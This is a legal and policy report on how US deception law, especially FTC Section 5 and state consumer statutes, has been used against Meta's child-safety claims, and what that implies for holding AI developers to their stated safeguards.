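# What enforcement against deceptive child safety claims teaches about holding AI developers to their stated safeguards

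## How a false safety claim becomes a legal matter

Consumer protection law in the United States forbids companies from deceiving the people who buy or use their products, including about safety. If a company tells parents that its app keeps strangers away from children, and the app does not, a regulator can bring a case over the false statement, even if no other rule required the company to keep strangers away. This is called claims-based enforcement, and regulators have used it against online services for more than two decades. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that in October 2026 a group of US states used this approach against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

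The central law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC explained that Congress deliberately used general words because any list of forbidden practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. The ban, which Congress added to the Act in 1938, can therefore cover a chatbot released in 2026.

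### The three elements of deception

The working definition of deception comes from a letter the FTC sent to the chairman of the House commerce committee in October 1983, over the dissent of two commissioners (FTC, 1983). The letter summarized the Commission's decided cases and set out three elements. First, a company must have made a representation, left something out or followed a practice that is likely to mislead. Second, the Commission must look at it from the position of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

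A representation can be express or implied. The FTC determines what an implied claim means from the whole page or advertisement, including how its phrases relate to each other, and sometimes from outside evidence of how people understood it. An omission counts when the company leaves out a qualification its message needed to avoid misleading people, but a company can leave out other useful facts without deceiving anyone. Because the standard is "likely to mislead", the FTC does not have to show that the statement actually fooled a parent. Intent to deceive is not one of the three elements either.

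A company is also not liable for every odd reading of its words. In the Commission's old example, selling Danish pastry is not deceptive just because a few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, the Commission considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the message. It has described children as "unqualified by age or experience" to suspect that a seller is exaggerating. Fine print may not correct a false headline, since reasonable people may read only the headline.

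The main exception is puffery, which is praise so vague or so obviously exaggerated that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. The FTC generally leaves puffery alone, but the exception can be narrower than sellers would like. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The Commission disagreed because, alongside the company's other inflated claims, the phrase would lead buyers to think the antenna was better than its rivals.

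Materiality is usually easy to establish in a case about a false safety claim. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. It considers materiality and injury the same concept and finds injury if people would have chosen differently without the deception, so a false safety claim can break the law even if no child has been harmed.

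The 1983 letter also gives a reason to watch safeguards in particular. The Commission wrote that it would look closely before bringing a case over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who depends on repeat customers has little reason to lie about them. Online safeguards are nearly the opposite, since a parent cannot see how many messages a filter let through.

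### One claim, taken through the test

A hypothetical messaging app has a page for parents that includes the line "our filter blocks strangers from messaging children". The filter uses the ages users entered at sign-up to stop accounts registered to adults from messaging accounts registered to under-16s. A 40-year-old man who registered as 14 can therefore message children, and a 12-year-old girl who registered as 19 gets no protection. The company's engineers know about both problems, and a help page several clicks away mentions that the filter "relies on age information provided by users".

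The claim that the system blocks strangers is an express statement of fact, so the dispute will be over what "blocks" means. The company will say that every parent knows no filter is perfect, which is a fair answer if one message in a million gets through. But a reasonable parent could well take the claim to mean that strangers in general cannot reach the child. That would include a stranger who gives a false birthday, who is probably the person the parent had in mind. If that reading is reasonable and the claim is false under it, it doesn't matter that another reading is more favorable to the company. The help page does little for the company, for the same reason that fine print does little to correct a headline. The company also can't dismiss the claim as puffery, because anyone with access to the system could test whether it blocks strangers. A statement such as "We care deeply about children's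 safety" would be different because it can't be tested that way. Because it is an express claim about safety, the statement about blocking strangers is presumptively material.

The facts are harder to establish. Whether the claim is false depends on how the filter behaved across many accounts, and the company holds those records. The case is weak if the filter stopped nearly every attempt and strong if it stopped six in ten. The 1983 letter contains no figure for how well a safeguard must work before a company may say that it works.

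### Unfairness, and rules that need no claim

If a company removed the safety claim from its page for parents but kept running the same leaky filter, a regulator could still try to build a deception case on the omission, but an unfairness case would be more natural. Under the test now in the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

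Risks to health and safety can meet that test. The FTC's example in 1980 was a case against Philip Morris, which had handed out free sample razor blades in a way that let them reach small children. Emotional harm ordinarily does not count, which makes it harder to bring a case about a child's distress. The Commission must also weigh the injury against the practice's benefits, such as teenagers making friends through open messaging, and against the burdens of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate. A deception case involves none of this weighing, because the regulator only has to establish what the company said, what the statement meant and whether it was true.

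The FTC has recently leaned the same way in AI cases. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) compares two of them. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews in bulk, and an earlier Commission had alleged that the service was unfair and gave users the means to deceive. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against the company, reasoning that the mere possibility of misuse by customers did not make the tool unlawful. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text and advertised it as built on a wide range of material, but the FTC alleged that its model had been trained mainly to classify academic writing. The order against Workado became final. DiResta concludes that the agency has pulled back from policing what AI products can do but still polices what companies say about them. A false statement is therefore currently a stronger basis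 for a federal case against an AI developer than a dangerous product.

A case can also rest on the breach of a specific rule, whatever the company said. For children's services the main one is the rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It covers commercial services directed to children under 13, and general services that actually know they are collecting personal information from such children. FTC's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide* lists eight duties. Operators must:

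- post a clear privacy policy
- notify parents directly and obtain verifiable consent before collecting a child's information, with limited exceptions
- let parents agree to collection while refusing disclosure to third parties, unless the service depends on it
- give parents access to the information, and the chance to have it deleted
- let parents stop further collection
- keep the information confidential and secure
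- keep it only as long as they need it
- ask for no more than an activity reasonably requires as the price of taking part

In 2025 a court could impose a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of the COPPA Rule, which states can also enforce. The FTC has since tightened the rule and set a compliance deadline of 22 April 2026, according to Hunton's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments* (2025).

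COPPA is a privacy law. It does not require a general service to ask anyone's age, and FTC staff tell parents that COPPA will not keep a child from seeing pornography. The invented filter could fail every day without breaching it. An app that knowingly took a ten-year-old's phone number without asking her parents would normally breach COPPA, even if the app's advertising were honest.

### From investigation to order

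The FTC is the main enforcer, but it cannot follow every lead. It refers criminal matters to the Justice Department. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue under the state's consumer protection law, which in most states resembles the FTC Act. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) argues that state attorneys general matter because they can take up smaller or more local problems that the FTC would miss, and that they would matter more while the FTC's aims under the second Trump administration remained uncertain. Consumer authorities abroad apply their own laws, and the FTC may use its investigative powers to help them.

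According to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers, a federal case starts with an investigation, which is generally not public. The agency can send a company a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena but can also require written answers to questions. The company may ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC can go to court. On 14 October 2026, the agency sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi reported that each ran to more than fifty pages and sought documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, along with marketing materials. A deception case needs both kinds of evidence, to show what the company did and what it told people.

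If the FTC then has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. Many companies settle at this point by signing a consent agreement. The company admits no liability, but it accepts a binding order and gives up its right to have a court review it. The Commission publishes the proposed order for comment, normally for thirty days, and then decides whether to make it final. Once the order is final, a federal district court can impose a civil penalty for each violation. These penalties give a consent order much of its force, because the FTC can seldom fine a company for a first deception.

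A company that contests the FTC's charges goes before an administrative law judge for a hearing much like a trial. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the full Commission, and the company can then go to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can also skip its own process and ask a federal court for an injunction.

### What AI developers say they do

AI developers now make many statements that this kind of enforcement might reach. A stated safeguard is any protection a company publicly claims to have. Some closely resemble what social media companies have long told parents they provide, such as age checks, content filters and protections for teenage users. Others concern the model itself, such as a test the developer runs before release or a condition it says must be met before it will release the model. The most elaborate are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes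 the severe risks it tests its most capable models for and what it will do if it finds them. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the time of the Paris AI summit in early 2025. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer follows its framework, which is the starting point of *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

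The argument that such promises are enforceable predates most of the frameworks. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Press and politicians stressed the word "voluntary", but within days a lawyer wrote, "Actually, the FTC can enforce these pledges," in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a post for the law firm Kelley Drye.

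Senior officials of each company had publicly affirmed the commitments, and at least some of the companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its promises to consumers, whether it made them in a contract, a blog post or a public forum. It had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with the voluntary US-EU programmes for transferring personal data. Some of the AI commitments were also specific enough to check, notably the promises to test models internally and externally for listed risks and to report their capabilities and limitations to users. The FTC itself later took a similar position on privacy. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes it telling companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made".

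Kelley Drye conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway, that the companies had agreed only to what they wanted, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements. The last concession seems the most serious, because a company's agreement to settle doesn't show how a judge would rule. Materiality is also a problem. The data-transfer promises concerned people's own information, whereas a promise to test a model for severe risks to the public is further from anything a customer weighs when choosing a chatbot. A developer could argue that nobody subscribes because of a risk framework. The presumption that express claims are material helps the regulator, but it may not settle the point. Some states have since passed laws that directly address what developers publish about frontier risks.

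In September 2026 six companies signed a successor at the White House, promising internal controls on their models and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it, and that Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with bad actors. On the 2023 argument that omission changes nothing, since the companies made their promises in public and the FTC Act applies to them anyway. News of the FTC's investigation into AI developers came a day after the signing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The content of the promises is the weaker point. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the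 scope and scale of their own oversight. It is hard to show that a company broke a promise if it can fill in the terms later.

Whether the law of deception can hold AI developers to their safeguards therefore depends partly on doctrine but mostly on what happens in practice, and the record on children's services can help to show that. The law can hold a company to a safety claim only if someone finds out that the claim is false, a regulator proves it and imposes a penalty that the company would rather have avoided, and the company then stops the deception.

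## How false claims come to light

Outsiders usually cannot see a company's records of how often a safeguard fails, and published safety statistics do not show this either. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which give the "prevalence" of content that breaks its rules. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that these reports do not adequately disclose the risks to young users. An expert witness had testified that the reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. The reports are also hard to find. App users have to go through a menu, then the help pages, then the community guidelines to reach them, and there is no link at sign-up.

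Evidence that a safety claim is false tends to come from people who go looking for it, from former employees, or from files that a court orders the company to open.

### Test accounts

The most direct way to test a company's promise to protect children from strangers is to pose as a child and see who makes contact. In August 2023, four months before New Mexico sued Meta, investigators in the office of Attorney General Raúl Torrez created a Facebook account for Issa Bee, an invented 13-year-old girl. The account soon had more than 6,700 followers, most of them men aged 18 to 40, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico attorney general sues Meta, alleging child exploitation*. Men sent her sexually explicit photos, and one offered her $5,000 a week to be his "sugar baby". The investigators also created an account for an invented mother, with a profile that suggested she was interested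 in trafficking her daughter. The mother's account reached Facebook's limit of 5,000 friends within three days without any promotion.

The investigators then tested how Meta responded to complaints. They used Issa's account to report a group several times, but the group stayed up, and after the last report Facebook told her to leave it. Several other posts they had reported were still online days before the state sued, according to the Rio Rancho Observer's *‘Not safe spaces for children’*. Investigators said that no algorithm flagged and no safety system caught the adults' contact with the account, Fortune (2026) reported. Testing the complaint process strengthens a case considerably. A company can answer a single bad message by saying that no filter is perfect, but that answer is weak once someone has reported a particular group and the company has left it up.

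A former Meta safety investigator ran another operation in 2023 for Motley Rice, the law firm that represented the state, and described it in the Community Standards podcast episode *Lowest Hanging Fruit*. The investigator had two weeks and could not contact anyone known to be a minor. The investigator bought an old Facebook account and abruptly turned it into the profile of a 14-year-old girl, reasoning that any working detection system should flag the change. Facebook did not lock the account, and the investigator used it to join close to a dozen teen dating groups. Adults who had been told that the girl was 14 asked for sexual pictures.

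Meta's help pages tell parents that the company restricts adults from starting private chats with teenagers they are not connected to. According to the investigator, Meta had advertised this restriction since 2021, yet Facebook itself labeled the two people in every one of these conversations as not being friends. The conversations appear to contradict the promise, though Meta could argue over the word "start". In one exchange a man asked the girl to message him, and if she opened the chat, the adult did not start it. Most parents would probably not read the promise so narrowly, but an investigator using a decoy still needs to record who wrote first, because whether the claim was false may depend on it.

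The birth date used to register a decoy account also matters. If investigators register the account as an adult's and only then make it look like a child's, the protections for registered teenagers may never switch on. Such a test can show that the company misses obvious signs that a user is a child, but not that the filter fails for a child who gave her real age.

The tester's behavior can also affect the result. *Meta assails former executive at New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reported that Meta's side asked a former engineering director why he had been "lingering" on "disgusting" videos while testing Instagram's safety features. The question was hostile but reasonable, since a recommendation system offers more of whatever a user pauses on. A decoy that posts a greeting and waits is less open to this criticism than one that joins groups and asks for introductions. The profile of Issa's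 mother is the extreme case. It shows whom Facebook allowed to gather around an apparent trafficker, which is alarming, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary 13-year-old would encounter.

Decoys are also bad at measuring how often something happens. When New Mexico sued, Meta replied that it had disabled more than half a million accounts in one month for breaking its child safety policies. That could be true even if everything that happened to Issa Bee is also true. The state tried to show scale by counting search results for certain content exploiting children. It reported 19,900 on Instagram and 15,900 on Facebook, compared with 646 on Pornhub. But raw counts depend on how much material of every kind a site holds, so they cannot support the state's conclusion that such content was more than ten times as prevalent on Meta's services.

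At trial, Meta attacked the investigation. Its lawyers accused the state of using hacked or stolen accounts and photos of real children who had not consented, according to Duffy's *Meta is accused of enabling child sexual exploitation*. A Meta spokesman called the operation "ethically compromised", while Torrez called the criticism a "distraction". The podcast partly supports Meta's accusation, because the investigator bought an account and copied a girl's photo from a public profile. Engadget's *Meta faces another lawsuit over child safety* reports that the attorney general's office used AI-generated photos for its test accounts, which is clearly the better practice.

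*Meta defense in New Mexico trial rebuts 'marketplace for predators' allegation* (Hughes, 2026) reported that Meta also got most of the information about the state's civil investigation into child sexual abuse material thrown out. Jurors did hear some details of the undercover work, but a regulator that builds a case on decoys alone risks losing much of it before the jury deliberates.

New Mexico's second decoy operation, which began in December 2023, addressed doubts about whether the adults who contact decoys are real people with real intentions. Fortune (2024) reported that it ended the following May with charges against three men accused of using Meta's services to solicit children. Police arrested two of them at a motel, where they allegedly expected to meet a 12-year-old girl. The state then used a decoy to investigate another company, setting up an account for a 14-year-old named Heather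 before suing the owner of Snapchat in 2024, according to ABC News' *New Mexico attorney general sues company behind Snapchat alleging child sexual extortion*.

### Insiders and leaked files

A decoy shows what happened to one account, but not what the company already knew when it made its claims. Finding that out usually requires obtaining internal documents.

The best-known disclosures about Instagram came in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published a series based on files that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before leaving. The files included the company's own research from 2019 and 2020 on how Instagram affected teenage girls' feelings about their bodies. Outside researchers could survey teenagers themselves, but only internal files could show that the company had done such research and knew the results.

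Arturo Béjar, another insider, contributed mainly through testimony. He was the senior director of engineering in charge of Meta's Protect and Care team from 2009 to 2015, and returned from 2019 to 2021 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. Béjar told the New Mexico jury that he had tried to warn executives after his own 14-year-old daughter received sexual solicitations on Instagram. He also explained that the software Instagram uses to connect people by their interests can help a man who is interested in little girls find them.

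By itself that is an engineer's opinion about how a product behaves, but Meta's own files supported it. In an internal document from June 2019, Meta's staff reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who build trust with children in order to abuse them, belonged to teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote in a chat that one feature, People You May Know, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. A careful reader would want to know how the employee arrived at that figure. When the judge found in August 2026 that Meta's features recommended children's accounts to predators, he relied on these documents and on Béjar. The decoys helped to start the case, but the judge did not need them for this finding.

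Evidence from insiders has limits. What they know goes out of date once they leave, and Béjar's second period at Meta ended two years before New Mexico sued. They may hold grudges or have seen only part of a very large company. Some of their evidence is also too general to prove much. Brian Boland, a former vice president, testified that he did not believe safety was a priority for Meta's leaders when he left in 2020. That may well be right, but it does not show that any particular statement to parents was false. Meta's general response is that the state selected a few documents and ignored the rest. Leaks are especially open to that criticism because the person who copies the files chooses which ones to take.

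Companies take insider testimony seriously enough to try to block it. Before four states' claims against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, the company asked for sanctions that would have barred a whistleblower from testifying. The judge refused and called the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

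### Automated tests, complaints and breaches

Researchers can test claims about data without decoys or insiders. They can install an app on a phone that logs everything the app sends, let a program tap through the screens, and compare the log with the privacy policy. If a developer promises in the policy not to share a child's location, but the app sends it to an advertising company, the log proves the claim false. Because the test is automated, researchers can run it on a whole category of apps and measure how often such claims are false, rather than relying on the individual examples that decoys provide.

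However, the method cannot show what the company does with data after it leaves the phone, or whether the company actually knew that a user was under 13, which matters under COPPA. It also does little to test claims about contact with strangers, because a stranger's message looks like any other traffic until someone reads it.

Complaints arise from real harm to real children, but they rarely mention a company's promises. A New Mexico state investigator testified that his unit receives dozens of reports a month about children in the state who were victims of sextortion on Instagram, in which someone threatens to release intimate images. Many reports come from the platforms themselves, and the unit's commander testified that most of those from Meta were "junk tips". Police needed a warrant to view the contents of about three-quarters of them, because nobody at Meta had reviewed the material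 first. A former school principal described spending parts of her working day reporting problems to Instagram on behalf of pupils.

A regulator can use complaints like these to decide where to look, but not to determine how many children the safeguard protected or whether the company promised more than it delivered. Advocacy groups can help answer those questions by collecting complaints and comparing them with the company's public statements, but they have no power to demand the company's records. A security breach can expose a false claim much more abruptly. If a company has told parents that it encrypts children's messages and a hacker publishes them in readable form, the company can hardly defend its claim. However, breaches only test claims about security, and regulators cannot choose when they happen.

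### Documents a company has to hand over

A regulator can also demand information from the company. Original documents are better than written answers, because the company drafts the answers and the regulator may have nothing to check them against. A lawsuit gives the state a right to far more of these documents.

The New Mexico findings show how much those documents can add, particularly about scale. In an August 2022 presentation, "Late Night Use", Meta's staff reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behavior associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at hours likely to cut into their sleep. In a June 2023 presentation, they wrote that "teens have worse integrity experiences than adults". "Integrity" is the industry's word for safety from abuse and harmful content. A state would need thousands of decoys to estimate such numbers, if it could do so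 at all. An AI developer's internal test results would be the same kind of evidence.

Enforcers who obtain a company's internal documents may not be free to publish them. New Mexico blacked out passages that drew on Meta's internal material in the complaint it filed. The public could not read them until 17 January 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that employees' messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021 showed Meta was aware that adult strangers could contact children. In the federal case in Oakland, the judge complained in June 2026 about the "shocking" and "ridiculous" number of requests Meta had made to keep evidence sealed, according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*.

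Even an unsealed document may not show who read it, which is the most useful fact. A company can say that a worrying presentation was one junior researcher's view and never reached the people who wrote the public statements. In August 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce data showing who had viewed and worked on dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*. Outsiders are unlikely to get such records without a court order.

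### How long each route took

The table shows how long six pieces of evidence against Meta existed before the public could see them. For the trial exhibits, the delay is an upper limit, since some may have become public earlier in other lawsuits.

| Evidence | Route | Dates from | Public by | Delay | Complaint and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account of an invented 13-year-old | Test account | August 2023 | December 2023 | 4 months | New Mexico, December 2023; verdict in March 2026, further judgment in August 2026 |
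| Research on Instagram and teenage girls | Leak | 2019–2020 | September 2021 | About 2 years | Multistate suit, 2023; settlement approved in August 2026 |
| Staff messages about adults contacting children | Lawsuit | 2020–2021 | January 2024 | 2 to 4 years | New Mexico, as above |
| Chat about People You May Know | Lawsuit | October 2020 | 2026 trial | Up to about 5½ years | New Mexico, as above |
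| Finding on recommendations to groomers | Lawsuit | June 2019 | 2026 trial | Up to about 7 years | New Mexico, as above |
| Report on "addictive-like" features | Lawsuit | 2018 | February 2026 | Up to about 8 years | New Mexico, as above |

Test accounts were by far the fastest route. The state decided when to start, needed nobody's permission, and could publish the results as soon as it sued. But the comparison slightly overstates their speed, because the time for a test account is counted only from when somebody decides to look. Meta had advertised its restriction on adults' messages since 2021. The public waited roughly two to three years from then for New Mexico's evidence and four to five for a verdict.

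Leaks came next, and they depend on luck. Nobody can say how long the Instagram research would have stayed private if Haugen had not copied it. Litigation was the slowest route. In the last four rows of the table, the state filed its complaint before the public saw the evidence. A regulator needs some other reason to sue, or at least to investigate, before it can get the documents that make the case strong.

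Most of the remaining delay came after the complaint. New Mexico sued on 5 December 2023, and the jury returned its verdict more than two years and three months later, on 24 March 2026. The second judgment, in August, brought the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Meta said it would appeal, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The multistate case took slightly longer. Dozens of states sued in October 2023, about two years after the leaks, and a judge approved the settlement on 26 August 2026, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026).

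### What legal privilege can keep hidden

Even in a lawsuit, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks legal advice. There is a good reason for this, since people may not consult a lawyer if they fear their questions will appear in court. But the company initially decides which communications qualify. If it sends its safety research through its lawyers and marks the whole exchange as privileged, the regulator may never learn what the researchers found.

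A dispute in Washington, D.C., came close to that situation. The District had sued Meta over harm to teenagers' mental health and asked for internal documents that Meta said were privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams ordered the company to produce them under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. She found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" or "limit" parts of their research to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reported that Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

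Regulators cannot count on the exception, because other judges have been more cautious about applying it. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported that a federal judge in California held in January 2026 that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users. The D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand in July, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, had urged the court to reverse what it regarded as an expansion of the exception. Meta had to meet a demanding test on appeal, so the court's refusal to step in does not mean it would have ruled the same way.

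The dispute in Oakland was about a more basic question, whether Meta had applied the ordinary test for privilege correctly. During the trial in August 2026, the judge called the company's in-house lawyer "absolutely wrong" about the standard, according to Law360's *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns*. The states then asked her to make Meta review all its privilege claims again. Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial* quotes their lawyer as saying it seemed "logically impossible" for Meta to have described the wrong standard in only one document. That seems a fair inference. If the person explaining the rule has it wrong, the people applying it to thousands of files may too, and the other side cannot check files it has never seen.

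The judge was still raising concerns about privilege at the hearing where she approved the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. In September a federal judge in California ordered Meta to look again at its privilege claims on 300 documents, this time after lawyers for other plaintiffs alleged a "culture of privilege abuse". Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reported that the lawyers cited as evidence Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand lawyers use when they log a withheld document. The hats may have been just a joke. The states had settled before that order, so anything Meta had wrongly withheld would come too late for their trial.

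## What has to be proved, and what courts have found

An internal document helps to prove deception only if it contradicts something the company told people. The difficulty of proving a claim false depends largely on its wording. Vague assurances are the hardest to prove false, and implied claims are a little easier. Published rules are easier still, then promises about a named feature, and claims that give a number are the easiest.

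### From vague assurances to numbers

After a New Mexico jury found against it in March 2026, Meta said, "We work hard to keep people safe on our platforms," according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Meta used the same words when it lost again in August, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The statement is puffery, because nobody can measure "hard" and it would be true even if the work had achieved very little. But Meta also said in March that it was "clear about the challenges" of finding and removing bad actors. That is a claim of fact, and it was central to the case because the state alleged that Meta had hidden those problems.

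A company can also imply that its product is safe without saying so. The regulator then has to prove what people understood before it can prove that they were misled. Much of New Mexico's case against Meta was of this kind. Morgan Lee of the Associated Press reported that jurors worked through a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including how common posts about teen suicide were and how its algorithms favored sensational or harmful content. Under the FTC's definition, such omissions are deceptive only if they make the company's message misleading, so a regulator has to connect each one to something the company told people.

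Published rules can also be hard to prove deceptive. Meta bans children under 13, but strictly the ban only states who may use the service, and that stays true however many ten-year-olds ignore it. A regulator has to show that parents took the ban as a promise of enforcement and that Meta did not enforce it. The checklist included Meta's alleged silence about its problems in enforcing the ban. A rule about the company's own conduct is easier to test. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a separate New Mexico trial, mainly about privacy, in September 2026. Jurors watched a recorded deposition in which the state's lawyer questioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about "cross-check", a list of politicians, celebrities and other prominent users whose posts got special review. Such a list would be enough to disprove a claim that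 everyone gets the same treatment.

When a company names a feature or makes a specific promise, the regulator may only have to count to show that the claim was false. After the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles, Facebook promised to tell users when apps had misused their data. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judge in the privacy case found Facebook had notified users of just two apps out of thousands. Someone with an AI developer's records could similarly check a promise to run a particular test before every release by counting the releases and the tests.

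Numerical claims are even easier to check. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent accurate", and the FTC alleged that independent testing had found a much lower rate, according to the lawyer Laura Kim. The figure is clear enough that nobody has to establish how a reasonable consumer would understand it. Anyone with access to the detector can run it on texts of known origin and count the mistakes, without needing leaked or subpoenaed documents. Kim also described a case against Cleo AI, which agreed to pay $17 million over allegedly misleading promises about the size and timing of its cash advances. The FTC could check those promises against what customers received.

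However, outsiders can easily check a number only if they can count everything that went into it. In the privacy case, Facebook argued that it removes 99% of the content that breaks its standards (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). Users can't check that figure because they can't find out how much harmful content Facebook missed. Schuettler reported that jurors did not think the state had proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19. A percentage that users can't check may be safer for a company than a plain promise to notify people.

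Workado and Cleo AI both settled, so neither case shows what a court would have required. The two New Mexico trials are more useful because Meta contested the claims in front of juries.

### The child safety verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, after the undercover operation described earlier. According to Motley Rice, the state's law firm, the complaint alleged that Meta had misrepresented or omitted important facts and had failed to protect children from predators. The state brought the claims about Meta's statements under its Unfair Practices Act and also asked the court to end a "public nuisance". Meta first moved the case to federal court and later argued that New Mexico's courts had no jurisdiction over it. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court rejected that argument in June 2024.

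Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the trial in two. A jury considered the Unfair Practices Act claims from 2 February to 24 March 2026. To avoid confusing the jurors, Biedscheid excluded most of the evidence about harm to the state as a whole and had them focus on what Meta had told adolescents. Lee reported that they considered specific safety statements by Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis.

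The FTC can establish deception without proving intent, but New Mexico's penalties apply to willful violations, so the state needed evidence of what Meta knew. The court's findings describe plenty of it. In a May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals", Meta's staff combined research on the adolescent brain with nearly 80 of the company's own studies. They wrote that teenagers' appetite for novelty and reward leaves them "very vulnerable", especially without a mature frontal cortex to restrain them. Another slide had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". In June 2023, Meta's researchers reported that the youngest users felt the app interfered with their lives more than older users did.

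None of these documents proves that a statement was false. A company can know that teenagers are vulnerable and truthfully say that it works hard to protect them. The documents matter more if an executive told parents that a risk was small, or described a protection without mentioning that staff knew it often failed. They also make it difficult for the company to call such a statement an honest mistake.

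The jury found Meta liable for deception and for an "unconscionable" trade practice, which roughly means taking grossly unfair advantage of consumers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that jurors concluded Meta hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services. According to the legal news service MLex, they counted 37,500 violations on the deception claim and made a similar finding on the unconscionable practice, which doubled the fine. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the 75,000 violations came to $375 million, half of it for deception.

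Biedscheid had told jurors to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The state wanted them to count all 208,000 of Meta's monthly teenage users in New Mexico, according to Quartz. At $5,000 per teenager on each of two claims, that makes $2.08 billion, which matches the roughly $2 billion the state sought. A juror told the Santa Fe New Mexican that the jury's figure was an estimate of how many teenagers may have been affected.

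The jury's count of 37,500 is about 18% of those 208,000 users. In effect, the jury accepted that most teenagers would have used Instagram or Facebook even if Meta had been candid about the risks. That seems realistic, since teenagers use the apps their friends use. Accepting this also makes the count easier to defend on appeal, although the 18% can only have been a rough estimate.

### What the judge ordered in August

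Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim himself in May 2026. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. Meta argued that a court dealing with a polluting factory can make it stop the pollution and clean up, but cannot close it or run it. The judge called the comparison helpful and used it against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

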